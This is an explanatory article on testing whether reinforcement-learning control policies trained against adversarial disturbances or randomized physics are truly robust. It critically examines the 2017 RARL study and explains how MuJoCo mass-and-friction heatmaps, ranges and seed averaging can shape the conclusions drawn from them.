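# How to test whether a control policy trained against disturbances is really robust

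## What is tested when a control policy is called robust?

A control policy is a rule that maps what a robot's controller observes, such as joint angles and speeds, to its next action, usually a set of motor torques. In reinforcement learning, a program learns this rule by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward after each action, such as for forward speed or staying upright, and adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the total reward over one episode, sometimes with later rewards discounted.

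Trial and error on a real robot is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so most training happens in a simulator, a program that computes how a body moves under given forces. No simulator gets the physics exactly right. The real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, or the real torso heavier, so a policy that runs well in simulation may fall over on hardware. A robust policy keeps its return high under such changes without further training. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark suite for this problem, defines the goal as the best worst-case performance across a set of environments. This uncertainty set is the range of environments or disturbances over which someone claims robustness, and the claim has no definite meaning unless the set is specified.

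Much of the research uses MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and a handful of standard tasks:

- **InvertedPendulum:** a cart slides along a rail and has to keep a pole balanced upright.
- **Hopper:** a one-legged figure with a torso, thigh, leg and foot hops forward in a vertical plane, using three motorised joints.
- **HalfCheetah:** a flat, two-legged runner with six motors earns reward for running forward fast.
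- **Walker2d:** a flat, two-legged figure walks forward, also on six motors.
- **Ant:** a four-legged robot with eight motors moves forward in three dimensions.

Each task has a nominal environment: the unmodified simulator, with default masses and friction and no disturbance.

### A game between two learners

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, proposed training the policy against an opponent. Their method, RARL for short, has two learned agents. The protagonist does the task. The adversary disturbs the robot, within a set limit. At every time step $t$ both agents receive the state $s_t$; the protagonist picks an action $a^1_t$ and the adversary picks a disturbance $a^2_t$. The simulator computes the next state from both. The protagonist then receives the reward $r$ and the adversary receives $-r$, which makes the game zero-sum: whatever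 one side gains, the other loses. Writing $\mu$ for the protagonist's policy and $\nu$ for the adversary's, the objective is

$$\max_{\mu}\;\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a^1_t, a^2_t)\right].$$

A protagonist's worst-case return is its expected return against the adversary that lowers that return the most. The objective is to find the protagonist with the highest worst-case return. An exact solution would guarantee that no adversary with the same powers could push the protagonist's expected return below that value.

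Nobody can solve the game exactly for a neural network controlling a simulated robot, so RARL approximates the solution by taking turns:

1. Give both agents random initial weights.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run a batch of episodes in which both agents act, and update the protagonist to raise its return. Do this a fixed number of times.
3. Freeze the protagonist. Run new episodes, and update the adversary on the same rewards with the sign reversed. Again, do this a fixed number of times.
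4. Return to step 2, and stop after a preset number of rounds or when the policies settle.

The adversary has to keep learning because, as Pinto and colleagues point out, a protagonist trained against a fixed adversary could overfit to it. The method works with any standard algorithm for the updates and is still in use. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies the same alternating updates to small aircraft.

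The training loop achieves less than the formula describes. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the standard result that such a game has an equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither side can improve alone, when the sets of states and actions are finite. But a MuJoCo robot has continuous states and actions, and even where an equilibrium exists, alternating updates may not reach it. The trained protagonist has learned to cope with the sequence of adversaries that its own training run produced, and experiments are needed to find out whether it copes with anything else.

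The experimenter also sets a limit on the adversary, which fixes the uncertainty set that the training objective represents. With a limit of zero, RARL is ordinary reinforcement learning. The protagonist can never do the task if the limit is very large, and it learns nothing useful, so the experimenter picks a value in between.

### Forces, actions and randomized physics

In RARL the adversary applies forces to the robot's body. It pushes the pole on InvertedPendulum, the foot on Hopper, both feet on Walker2d, and the torso and both feet on HalfCheetah. Pinto and colleagues chose these points by hand and saw it as an advantage that the adversary could affect the robot in ways the protagonist's motors cannot.

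The other common adversary acts through the robot's motors. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define two versions. In one, the robot executes the blend $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha\bar{a}$, where $a$ is the protagonist's action, $\bar{a}$ is the adversary's, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the adversary's share. In the other, the adversary's action replaces the protagonist's with probability $\alpha$. They compare the blend to a constant interfering force and the replacement to a sudden push.

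Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, simply added the two actions instead, $a + \bar{a}$, limiting the protagonist's to between −1 and 1 and the adversary's to between −0.25 and 0.25. They applied the limits separately because, if only the sum were capped, the protagonist could cancel the adversary by holding its own command at the edge of the allowed range. On Hopper, this adversary can shift each of the three motor commands by up to a quarter of the protagonist's maximum, but it can't apply an outside force to the foot or torso.

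A disturbance can enter through a force on the body, the action, the observation, a physical parameter or the timing. This entry point is called the disturbance channel. The two adversaries above use different channels, so they define different uncertainty sets even when their limits look comparable.

The usual alternative to an adversary is domain randomization. Before each training episode, the program draws the robot's physical parameters at random from chosen ranges and keeps them for the whole episode. If $\xi$ stands for one such draw, $p(\xi)$ for the distribution it comes from, and $J_\xi(\theta)$ for the expected return of a policy with weights $\theta$ under that draw, training aims at

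$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[J_\xi(\theta)\big].$$

Domain randomization trains a policy for average performance over chosen ranges of simulator parameters, whereas the adversarial game trains it for worst-case performance. In the Hopper task, for example, Vinitsky and colleagues scaled the torso's mass and the friction by factors between 0.7 and 1.3. Researchers hope that the real robot lies somewhere inside the ranges. Choosing the ranges can take a lot of work. In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) counted between 31 and 67 parameters per task when they prepared three robot-arm tasks for transfer from simulation to reality. An adversary is appealing partly because it doesn't need such a list.

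### The bet that pushes can stand in for wrong physics

Doing without the list helps only if training against pushes also prepares a policy for masses and friction that differ from those in training. Pinto and colleagues hypothesize that differences between training and test conditions act like extra forces on the system, so a policy robust to all disturbances will also be robust to those differences. High friction, for instance, acts like an extra force at the contact point that opposes the motion. Tessler and colleagues apply the same reasoning to mass, treating a heavier robot as one that an adversary pushes in the opposite direction.

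There is real mechanics behind this. Take a body whose mass in the simulator is $m$ and in reality $m+\Delta m$, driven by a force $u$. Newton's law for the real body is $(m+\Delta m)\,\ddot{x} = u$, where $\ddot{x}$ is the acceleration. Move one term across and it becomes

$$m\,\ddot{x} = u - \Delta m\,\ddot{x},$$

which describes the simulated body with an additional force of $-\Delta m\,\ddot{x}$ acting on it. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, carry out the same rearrangement for a whole humanoid robot. Errors in its inertia, gravity terms, contact forces and motors all collect into one extra torque, which depends on the robot's state and acceleration. So for errors of this sort, the idea that wrong physics equals some extra force is exact.

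Some evidence from real robots also supports this. Valassakis and colleagues trained policies in a simulator with fixed parameters and added random forces. On their arm tasks, these policies did at least as well as policies trained with full domain randomization. However, the researchers allowed only limited tuning of either method, which probably favours the one with fewer settings, and the forces were random rather than chosen by a learned adversary.

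The word "all" in the hypothesis is a problem because training only ever supplies disturbances up to some size, in one channel, and in whatever pattern the adversary learned.

The adversary's force is too small to imitate many changes in physical parameters. In Zouitine and colleagues' version of the RARL setting for Hopper, the adversary's force on the foot ranges from −3 to 3 in each direction. In the simulator's usual units, 3 newtons is the weight of about 0.3 kilograms, and Hopper's torso has a nominal mass of 3.53 kilograms. Even if the adversary could push on the torso, it could imitate the added weight of a torso at most about 9% heavier. The same suite's parameter tests for Hopper vary friction from 0.1 to 3.0, around a nominal 1.0, and torso mass from 0.1 to 3.0, so most of the masses are far below nominal.

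It also matters where the force enters. Control theorists call a modelling error *matched* if it acts through the same channel as the control input, so that the controller could in principle cancel it directly, and *unmatched* otherwise. *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation* (2022) formally defines an error $f(x)$ as matched when it lies in the range of $B$ for every state $x$, where the matrix $B$ describes how control inputs enter the dynamics. Robots with fewer motors than ways to move routinely face unmatched errors. Hopper, for example, can move in six ways (forward, up, pitching, and bending at three joints) but has three motors. Extra torso weight pulls directly on the vertical motion, where no motor acts, so an adversary confined to the motor commands cannot reproduce it exactly at any strength. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their own adversary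 can represent only a "restricted class" of dynamical systems and that their tests may lie outside it.

A training disturbance can have the right size and act in the right place but still follow the wrong pattern. The term $-\Delta m\,\ddot{x}$ follows the acceleration at every instant, while random noise doesn't, and a learned adversary will produce such a pattern only if it happens to be harmful. Cha and colleagues tested this by adding springs, which none of the training methods had modelled, to the joints of their simulated humanoid. The springs act through joint torques, a channel that training had covered. When commanded to walk at 0.8 m/s, policies trained with random forces walked at 0.72 m/s without the springs and 0.06 m/s with them. Policies trained with torques that varied with the robot's state slowed from 0.83 to 0.36 m/s. This small simulated comparison suggests that covering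 a channel in training isn't enough.

Other errors, such as sensor noise and late motor commands, change the policy's observations or the timing of its actions rather than applying force to the body. Valassakis and colleagues had to add observation noise and delay separately, and Cha and colleagues randomized delay separately for every method they compared.

Transfer may still succeed. A policy trained to keep its balance under shoves may learn a cautious gait that also helps on ice, even if no shove resembled ice. But that success depends on what the policy happened to learn, and the equivalence of forces and modelling errors doesn't guarantee it. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) describes failure under changed dynamics as a gap that neither domain randomization nor existing adversarial methods fully close.

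### How far a test lies from training

Suppose a Hopper policy was trained against an adversary that pushes its foot with a force of at most 3 in each direction. An experimenter could test it in the following ways, ordered by how much they differ from its training conditions.

| Test | Example for Hopper | Within the training limit and channel? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The training adversary itself | The same foot-pushing agent that learned alongside the policy | Yes |
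| A new adversary with the same channel and limit | A fresh agent that learns to push the foot of the finished policy, again with at most 3 | Yes |
| The same channel, with another time pattern or a higher limit | A steady push of 2 in one direction, or a push of 6 | The steady push, yes; the push of 6, no |
| A different channel | A heavier torso, a slippery floor, noisy joint sensors, delayed motor commands | No |

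A good score against the training adversary is weak evidence that a policy is robust. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the wind is predictable, the robot learns to lean against it and may become unstable once the wind stops, even though its return looks fine throughout training.

Researchers describe the other tests in the table in much the same terms. Wu and colleagues report results against "previously unseen adversaries", meaning an adversary that they optimized further against the frozen protagonist, but that uses the same channel as in training. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, use "held-out" for a constant sideways force on a pendulum. On the double pendulum, their adversary was limited to ±5 and the test forces went up to 6, so most of the test forces were new only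 in their time pattern. Vinitsky and colleagues' "holdout" tests change the friction on individual parts of the robot's body, which is a different channel from their action adversary. They also held these tests out when choosing their training settings, for which they used a separate grid of mass and friction values.

These uses are all defensible, but they support different claims. A held-out adversary tests whether the policy solved the game it was trained on. Held-out masses test the hypothesis that forces applied during training can substitute for modelling errors. A policy could pass either test and fail the other.

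A test disturbance can differ from those used in training without being harder to handle. An adversary with a limit of 3 could choose a steady push of 2, so the best possible adversary under that limit would do at least as much harm. Lee and Lee state that their force sweep is not a worst-case evaluation, because nobody optimized the force against the controller. A slightly heavier torso belongs to a different channel, but it may still be much easier to handle than a well-trained adversary.

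The distance also depends on how each policy was trained. Lee and Lee compared their method with a domain-randomized policy whose training ranges covered the whole grid of test masses. Their own policy had been trained only with forces, so the mass grid was a change of channel for it. The same cell of the grid can therefore test transfer for one policy and give something close to a training score for the other. Readers can learn little about which method generalizes better by comparing the two scores without the training ranges.

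## What did the 2017 study of learned disturbance adversaries measure?

When Pinto and colleagues introduced RARL, they claimed that training succeeds more reliably from different random starting points, that the trained policies cope better with changed test conditions, and that they outperform ordinarily trained policies even when nothing disturbs the robot. They wrote that their experiments "conclusively demonstrate" all three claims. The evidence for reliable training is fairly good. The evidence for better performance without disturbances is mixed, and the evidence on changed conditions is hard to interpret because the study had only one baseline.

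### Fifty policies per task

The preprint covers InvertedPendulum, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer. Pinto and colleagues added Ant for the conference version. The adversary controlled a two-component force at each of the hand-chosen points, so it picked two numbers per time step on Hopper, four on Walker2d, six on HalfCheetah and eight on Ant, where it pushed all four feet. Swimmer is a flat robot with three links and two motorised joints that moves forward through a viscous fluid, and the adversary applied a three-component force to its centre.

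Both agents learned with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move a policy from its previous version. The only baseline was TRPO without an adversary. Every protagonist and adversary policy was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The researchers chose TRPO's settings by grid search but did not state which score they used to compare them.

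The researchers trained 50 policies with different seeds for each task. Both methods ran for 100 iterations on InvertedPendulum and 500 on the other tasks, but RARL used more simulation in total because it also ran episodes to update the adversary. Its protagonist may also have had more practice than the baseline, because the algorithm allows several protagonist updates per iteration and the study doesn't report how many were used.

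The 2017 paper also doesn't report the adversary's force limit. In the environments that Pinto released, the user sets it, and the example for InvertedPendulum uses 6. Researchers who rebuilt the method had to pick their own values. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of robust learning methods with a common set of tests, uses 5 newtons at the original points on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, while Zouitine and colleagues use 3 on Hopper. Without the original limits, we can't tell exactly which disturbances the 2017 policies were trained to withstand.

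### Return without any disturbance

Pinto and colleagues first tested the policies in the nominal environment. They plotted the mean and variance of the return over the 50 policies during training for HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2d. RARL reached a higher mean return on all four, and on Hopper its policies also varied much less from seed to seed. They left out InvertedPendulum because both methods solve it easily.

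The researchers then sorted the 50 final returns and plotted them by percentile. The left end of the plot shows the worst training run, the middle shows a typical one, and the right end shows the best. They highlighted gains on HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Hopper.

The study also reported the average return of each method's best policy. The table includes the Ant results from the conference version, and the figure after each ± is one standard deviation.

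| Task | Best TRPO policy | Best RARL policy | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 ± 0.0 | 1000 ± 0.0 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 | +351 (6.9%) |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 | −4 (−1.1%) |
| Hopper | 3614 ± 2.16 | 3590 ± 7.4 | −24 (−0.7%) |
| Walker2d | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 | +436 (8.0%) |
| Ant | 5299 ± 91 | 5482 ± 28 | +183 (3.5%) |

By this measure, RARL scores higher than the baseline without an adversary on three tasks, the same on one and very slightly lower on two. These results only partly support the general claim that RARL outperforms the baseline, but they usefully show that adversarial training did little or no harm to the best policies. The deviations in the table describe one selected policy per method. They don't show how much the best score would change if someone trained another 50 policies, so it's unclear how much of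 the lead on HalfCheetah or Walker2d comes from lucky seeds.

### How the averages and the best policies can disagree

On Hopper and Swimmer, RARL has the higher mean over seeds but the slightly worse best policy. Both can be true because training sometimes fails outright, which lowers the mean without affecting the best policy. Pinto and colleagues note that on Walker2d only a small fraction of runs produce stable walking.

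Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 50 baseline runs on Hopper learn to hop and score 3600, while the other 20 get stuck at 1000. Their mean is 2560. If 45 of 50 RARL runs learn to hop and score 3590, and the other 5 get stuck at 1000, their mean is 3331. RARL's mean is 771 higher because more of its runs learn to hop, even though its best policy scores 10 lower than the baseline's.

Which result matters depends on how many policies the user can train. Someone who can do 50 training runs in a simulator and recognise the best result will deploy that policy, and on Hopper will gain almost nothing from the adversary. For a user limited to one or two runs, the mean or the lower percentiles are more relevant, and RARL does better on those.

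Pinto and colleagues call this advantage robustness to initialization. It is a property of the training procedure, distinct from a finished policy's robustness to pushes or a heavier torso. They suggest that both arise because the adversary keeps steering the robot into situations it handles badly, which gives the protagonist more practice on hard cases. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate the mechanism.

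### A new adversary for each finished policy

In the next test, Pinto and colleagues froze each baseline and RARL policy and trained an adversary against it. They again plotted the returns by percentile over seeds, and the RARL policies scored higher.

Training a new adversary against each policy is a much better test than replaying the adversary from training, to which the protagonist may have overfitted. The baseline also faces an adversary fitted to its own weaknesses, instead of one that learned to exploit a RARL policy.

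The comparison still favours RARL because the test adversary uses the same disturbance channel as the training adversary. The researchers themselves attribute the result to their policy having trained on similar adversaries. A RARL Hopper is pushed on the foot throughout training, whereas the baseline Hopper is first pushed there at test time. The result is good evidence that training against pushes on the foot helps against new pushes on the foot, but it doesn't show whether it helps against other kinds of disturbance. The researchers also don't report how long the test adversaries trained or how many attempts each one got, so the scores are returns against the adversaries they happened to find and may be well above the worst-case return.

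Pinto and colleagues also looked at what the adversaries had learned. On InvertedPendulum, when the cart stood still and the pole was already tilting, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up to stay under the pole and risked running out of track. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have slowed down.

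On Hopper, the adversary pushed horizontally against the motion while the foot was in the air. Once the foot touched the ground, it pushed so as to counteract gravity and reduce friction. This matters for the hypothesis that pushes can stand in for wrong physics. If a foot presses on the floor with force $N$ and the friction coefficient is $\mu$, the floor can resist sliding with a force of at most $\mu N$. An upward push $F$ on the foot cuts this to

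$$\mu(N-F) = \mu\left(1-\frac{F}{N}\right)N,$$

which is the grip of a more slippery floor. So at least one adversary seems to have found a pattern of force that partly imitates low friction, without anyone programming it to. The observation comes from pictures of a single task, though, and no experiment checked whether this pattern is what helped Hopper on slippery floors.

### Sweeps over mass and friction

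The sweeps test the boldest part of the hypothesis. Every policy had trained with the simulator's standard masses and friction, which the researchers changed only at test time, so the RARL policies faced a disturbance channel they had not trained against.

In the mass sweep they varied the pendulum's mass on InvertedPendulum and the torso's mass on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and plotted average returns with standard deviations. They conclude that RARL policies "generalize significantly better". The ranges differ a lot between tasks, as the axes in the conference version show:

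- **InvertedPendulum:** the training mass is 4.89 and the axis extends to 250, about fifty times as much.
- **HalfCheetah:** the training mass is 6.36 and the axis covers 3 to 8, so the heaviest torso is about 26% heavier than in training.
- **Hopper and Walker2d:** the training mass is 3.53 for both. One axis ends at 4.5 and the other at 5, which is 27% and 42% above the training value.

For the legged robots, the study tested moderately heavier torsos, so its results don't support claims about a robot with twice its usual torso weight.

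The friction sweep covered only the legged robots, since friction plays no role in InvertedPendulum or Swimmer. Pinto and colleagues report that the baseline's return drops a lot when friction differs from its training value, and that RARL's drops less. They also varied mass and friction together for Hopper and HalfCheetah and plotted the returns as heatmaps, with friction labels from 0.7 to 1.15 for Hopper and from 0.2 to 0.65 for HalfCheetah. RARL scored higher for most combinations. They don't state how many combinations the baseline did better on, or by how much.

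The study shows almost all of its sweep results as curves and coloured squares. It has no table of returns at each mass or friction value, doesn't report the lowest return over the grid, and includes no statistical test to support the word "significantly". Readers can see that one curve lies above another but can't measure the gap precisely, and researchers who try to replicate the results have no exact values to compare with their own.

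The failed training runs also make the curves hard to interpret, because Pinto and colleagues don't specify whether the sweeps average over all 50 policies or use only the best ones. If they average over all 50, part of any gap between the methods may have nothing to do with mass. In the invented Hopper example, RARL would lead by 771 at every mass even if changing the mass harmed no policy, because more of its runs had learned to hop. The better measure is how far each method's return falls from its own value at the training mass. The reported drop in the baseline's return under changed friction is a comparison of this kind and, barring unlikely explanations, is the study's most direct evidence that robustness to pushes carries over to changes in physics.

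Pinto and colleagues left Swimmer out of both the mass and friction sweeps because these changes barely affect its policies, and they left Ant out of the mass sweep for the same reason. Omitting flat curves is reasonable, but ordinary training was already robust to the changes in these cases, so RARL had little to add. The published sweeps cover only tasks on which the baseline had room to fail, so their results overstate how much an adversary helps on a typical task.

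### What the design got right

Fifty seeds is a lot, even by current standards. Wu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, who both still include RARL in their comparisons, use five. The standard error of a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so with the same spread between seeds, a mean over five runs is about three times as uncertain as a mean over fifty. The difference is larger still when most runs fail. If each run has a one-in-five chance of producing a policy that can walk, the chance that none does is 33% with five seeds and about 0.001% with fifty.

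The researchers were also right to train an adversary against each frozen policy and to keep mass and friction fixed during training. If they had randomized mass and friction, nobody could have told whether a good score in the sweeps came from the randomization or from the pushes.

### The comparisons that are missing

RARL differs from its baseline, TRPO trained without disturbances, in several ways at once. Outside forces act on the protagonist at points that an expert selected, and a learning opponent sets their timing and strength. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of these differences. To isolate the effect of the learned opponent, the study would have needed to train a protagonist with random forces at the same points and with the same limit. Pinto and colleagues argue for a learned adversary over a random or fixed one, but they report no experiment that compares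 them.

A later experiment on four-legged robots suggests that training with random forces would have been a strong alternative to training against a learned adversary. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) trained a walking policy with random forces of up to 100 newtons. The policy withstood larger pushes than one without this training, but it still fell when a learned adversary applied forces of up to 100 newtons. Random pushes can therefore account for some of the gain over a policy trained without disturbances, but probably not all of it. It is unknown how much of the 2017 gain on Hopper or HalfCheetah they would have produced.

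The other missing baseline is training with randomized physics, for which a suitable method already existed. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) trained policies for Hopper and HalfCheetah in MuJoCo, also with TRPO and two hidden layers of 64 units. In each iteration, they simulated 240 robots with randomly drawn torso mass, friction, joint damping and joint inertia, and ran one episode on each. One version of the method used all 240 episodes for training, which is ordinary domain randomization, while the other used all of them for some initial iterations and then only the worst 10%. They tested the policies across combinations of mass and friction, plotted the results as heatmaps, and released their code.

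In their experiments, hopper policies trained at a single torso mass became unstable at even slightly different masses, while a policy trained on the worst 10% of episodes over a range of masses performed well at nearly every mass they tested. The omission matters more because a large improvement over single-model TRPO in a mass sweep was already possible without a learned adversary.

Rajeswaran and colleagues also trained a policy with the torso mass fixed at 6 and only the other three parameters varied. It still handled a broad range of torso masses, though a narrower one than when mass had varied too. Randomizing an incomplete list of parameters had therefore given some protection against errors in one missing from the list. This partly answers the objection Pinto and colleagues raise when they cite *EPOpt*, that nobody can list every parameter that might be wrong. A direct comparison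 would have left one parameter out of the randomized training and tested both methods across different values of it.

The published numbers can't replace that experiment because returns from the two studies aren't on the same scale. Rajeswaran and colleagues centred Hopper's torso mass on 6 rather than 3.53 and slightly modified the reward. Later work on force adversaries has started to provide this comparison. Lee and Lee, for instance, include domain randomization as a reference that uses no adversary.

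Pinto and colleagues chose by hand where the adversary applies force, using expert knowledge to target the robot's weak points, but they didn't compare these with other points, such as Hopper's torso instead of its foot. Vinitsky and colleagues found no consistent benefit from a single adversary acting through the motors, and they conjecture that the carefully selected points explain why their results differ from those of 2017. If they are right, part of RARL's success came from the researchers' knowledge of where a hopping robot is vulnerable, and someone applying the method to an unfamiliar robot would need the same kind of knowledge about that robot.

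## What can a heatmap of mass and friction show?

Many papers on adversarial training, including the 2017 study of RARL, support their claims with a parameter sweep, in which researchers run a trained policy at a series of masses, friction values or other physical settings. A heatmap shows a sweep over two parameters at once as a grid of coloured squares. It summarises thousands of episodes in one picture, but a few choices made in producing it can decide which method looks more robust.

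### From a frozen policy to a coloured grid

1. Freeze the policy, so that nothing it meets during the test changes its weights.
2. Choose two parameters and a list of multipliers for each, such as 0.7, 0.8 and so on up to 1.3 for both torso mass and friction. This gives 49 cells, and the cell at (1.0, 1.0) is the nominal environment.
3. For each cell, set the two parameters, keep them constant, and run several episodes from slightly different starting positions.
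4. Repeat with policies from other seeds.
5. Average the returns in each cell and convert the averages to colours.

With $K$ seeds and $N$ episodes per seed, the value in cell $c$ is

$$\hat J(c)=\frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{n=1}^{N}R_{k,n}(c),$$

where $R_{k,n}(c)$ is the return of seed $k$ in episode $n$. Five seeds and ten episodes per cell come to 2,450 episodes for each method on this grid.

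Researchers often also average the cells to get a single score for the grid. This score has the same form as the objective of domain randomization with every cell equally likely, so a policy trained with domain randomization over the same range was optimized for nearly the quantity the test measures. The score also gives equal weight to the nominal cell and to cells that no real robot will resemble.

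### Plateaus, cliffs and interactions

The nominal cell is usually surrounded by a plateau, a region where the return stays roughly level. A wide plateau means that the policy tolerates large errors in the simulator, but the return there also has to be high. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a baseline called M2TD3, which trains for the worst physical parameters in a preset range. On the nominal Hopper, its return averaged 362, compared with 3270 for ordinary TRPO and 3280 for AD-RRL, the method the paper introduces. Even if M2TD3's return stayed at 362 for every mass and friction value, the policy would perform too poorly to be worth using.

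A cliff is a sharp drop in return between neighbouring cells, and on a legged robot it usually means that the robot falls. If the return is 3000 at a mass multiplier of 1.2 and 600 at 1.3, the policy's limit lies between the two, and only a finer grid can locate it. Averages near a cliff can mislead because the standard Hopper task ends the episode when the robot falls. An average of 1500 may mean that every episode went moderately well, or that half scored 3000 and the rest ended almost at once.

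A heatmap also shows how quickly the return falls as mass and friction move away from their training values. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) trained policies against a group of adversaries, with both multipliers fixed at 1.0. On Hopper, the average return fell more slowly away from that centre than it did for the baselines, and about equally in each direction. They interpreted both features as signs of stability and predictability. The slower fall is evidence of robustness, but the symmetry is harder to interpret, since a heavier torso and a lighter one are different problems and a good policy needn't do equally well on both.

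The main advantage of a heatmap over separate sweeps is that it can show interactions between mass and friction. Suppose a policy scores 3000 in the nominal environment, 2800 with a heavy torso and 2700 on a slippery floor. If the two losses added up, the policy would score 2500 with both changes. If it scores 900 instead, the interaction lowers the score by another 1600, which neither single-parameter sweep would show.

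The AD-RRL experiments varied one parameter at a time, such as mass, friction or gravity for Hopper and HalfCheetah, and motor strength for a robot arm. With ten values per parameter, three separate sweeps that share the nominal setting need only 28 settings, while the full three-way grid needs 1,000. But the separate sweeps never test a heavy torso on a slippery floor. A two-parameter heatmap similarly misses combinations with any third parameter, which stays at its nominal value.

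### How the range picks the winner

In an invented example, an experimenter tests two policies at five torso masses. Policy A runs fast but falls when the torso is heavy, so it scores 3000 in four cells and 500 in the fifth. Policy B is slower and steadier, and scores 2300 in four cells and 2000 in the fifth. A has the higher mean, 2500 to 2240.

Now the experimenter extends the grid by three cells. They could be mild, like the first four, or harsh, like the fifth.

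| Grid | Mean of A | Mean of B | Higher mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four mild cells, one harsh | 2500 | 2240 | A |
| Seven mild cells, one harsh | 2688 | 2263 | A |
| Four mild cells, four harsh | 1750 | 2150 | B |

The policies are the same in every row. A gains 700 over B in each mild cell and loses 1500 in each harsh one, so if $p$ is the share of mild cells, A leads when

$$700\,p > 1500\,(1-p), \quad\text{that is, when } p > 0.68.$$

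The choice of range determines $p$, often without the experimenter realizing it. A careful experimenter would base the range on how wrong the simulator could plausibly be about the real robot, and would set it before seeing any scores.

Published ranges for the same robot can differ enough to test opposite errors. The 2017 mass sweep for Hopper included torsos heavier than nominal, but Zouitine and colleagues used only lighter ones. A policy that can't keep a heavier robot upright could do badly in the first sweep and well in the second.

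Even with fixed endpoints, the spacing of the mass multipliers changes the balance between light and heavy robots. Between 0.5 and 2.0, equal steps of 0.25 give two multipliers below 1 and four above it, so heavy robots get more weight. Equal ratios give 0.5, 0.63, 0.79, 1, 1.26, 1.59 and 2, with three on each side of 1.

### What the multiplier multiplies

"Mass times 1.25" could refer to the torso alone or to every part of the robot, and these are different tests. A heavier torso shifts the robot's centre of mass upwards. If every part becomes 25% heavier, the centre of mass stays where it was. All the inertias and weights grow by the same factor, so the robot moves as if its masses were normal and its motors had only $1/1.25 = 80\%$ of their strength. (This is exact apart from effects such as joint damping, which don't scale with mass.) A whole-body mass sweep is therefore close to a sweep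 over motor strength, and a grid of whole-body mass against motor strength would contain many near-duplicates.

Friction is similarly ambiguous. By default, when two surfaces touch, MuJoCo uses the larger of their two friction coefficients. If the foot's coefficient is higher than the floor's, halving the floor's changes nothing, but halving both cuts the grip in half. Tests that scale each body part's friction separately can also produce contrasts, such as a sticky foot and a slippery shin, that a single multiplier can't.

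Some parameters barely affect the task. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023) found an extreme case in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, where a pendulum's pole had a default mass of zero. Multiplying that mass would have had no effect, so they raised the default to 0.1 before testing different pole masses.

A less obvious case is the pole on a cart. For a pole of mass $m$ whose centre of mass is a distance $l$ from the pivot, at an angle $\theta$ from vertical, on a cart with acceleration $a$,

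$$I\ddot\theta = m g l\sin\theta - m l a\cos\theta .$$

The pole's moment of inertia $I$ is proportional to $m$, so the mass cancels. For a given cart motion, a heavy pole tips over at the same rate as a light one. A heavy pole pushes back harder on the cart, so the motor has to push harder too. But a sweep to fifty times the nominal pole mass, like the one in 2017, is less extreme than it sounds.

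If one axis of a seven-by-seven heatmap has no effect, its 49 cells represent only seven distinct tests. The same can happen in part of a grid: once a foot grips without slipping, extra friction may change little, so several columns repeat the same easy condition. These repeated columns raise the share of mild cells, which favours policies like A.

### Seeds that fail in different places

Averaging over seeds can hide failures. For example, five policies from the same method might each score 3000 in every cell except one, where the policy falls immediately and scores about zero. If the bad cell is different for each seed, the averaged heatmap has five cells at about 2400 and the rest at 3000. Every policy fails completely in one setting, but the average makes the method look only slightly weak in five.

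Averaging across seeds also hides sudden failures. If the five policies fail abruptly at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% extra mass, the average return declines in even steps, which looks like graceful degradation, but a user deploys only one policy, and its performance will drop suddenly. To find such failures, researchers have to examine each seed's grid before averaging, for instance by counting the cells below some minimum useful return and then averaging the counts.

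Dong and colleagues plotted the distribution of returns over their grid and noted that their own method had no extremely low values. But each value was an average over ten seeds, so individual policies may still have failed in some cells.

Wu and colleagues report results that differ widely between seeds. Their method, RACER, adds a penalty when two networks that estimate future return disagree. They compared several penalty strengths on Hopper-Stand, a task in which a one-legged robot has to stay upright. At a strength of $10^{-4}$, the robustness score averaged 131.8 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 143.5. Returns on this task can't be negative, so some seeds must have scored far below the average and others far above it. A strength of $10^{-2}$ gave a slightly lower mean, 122.0, but a standard deviation of only 33.5. Someone who can train only once might well prefer the second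 setting.

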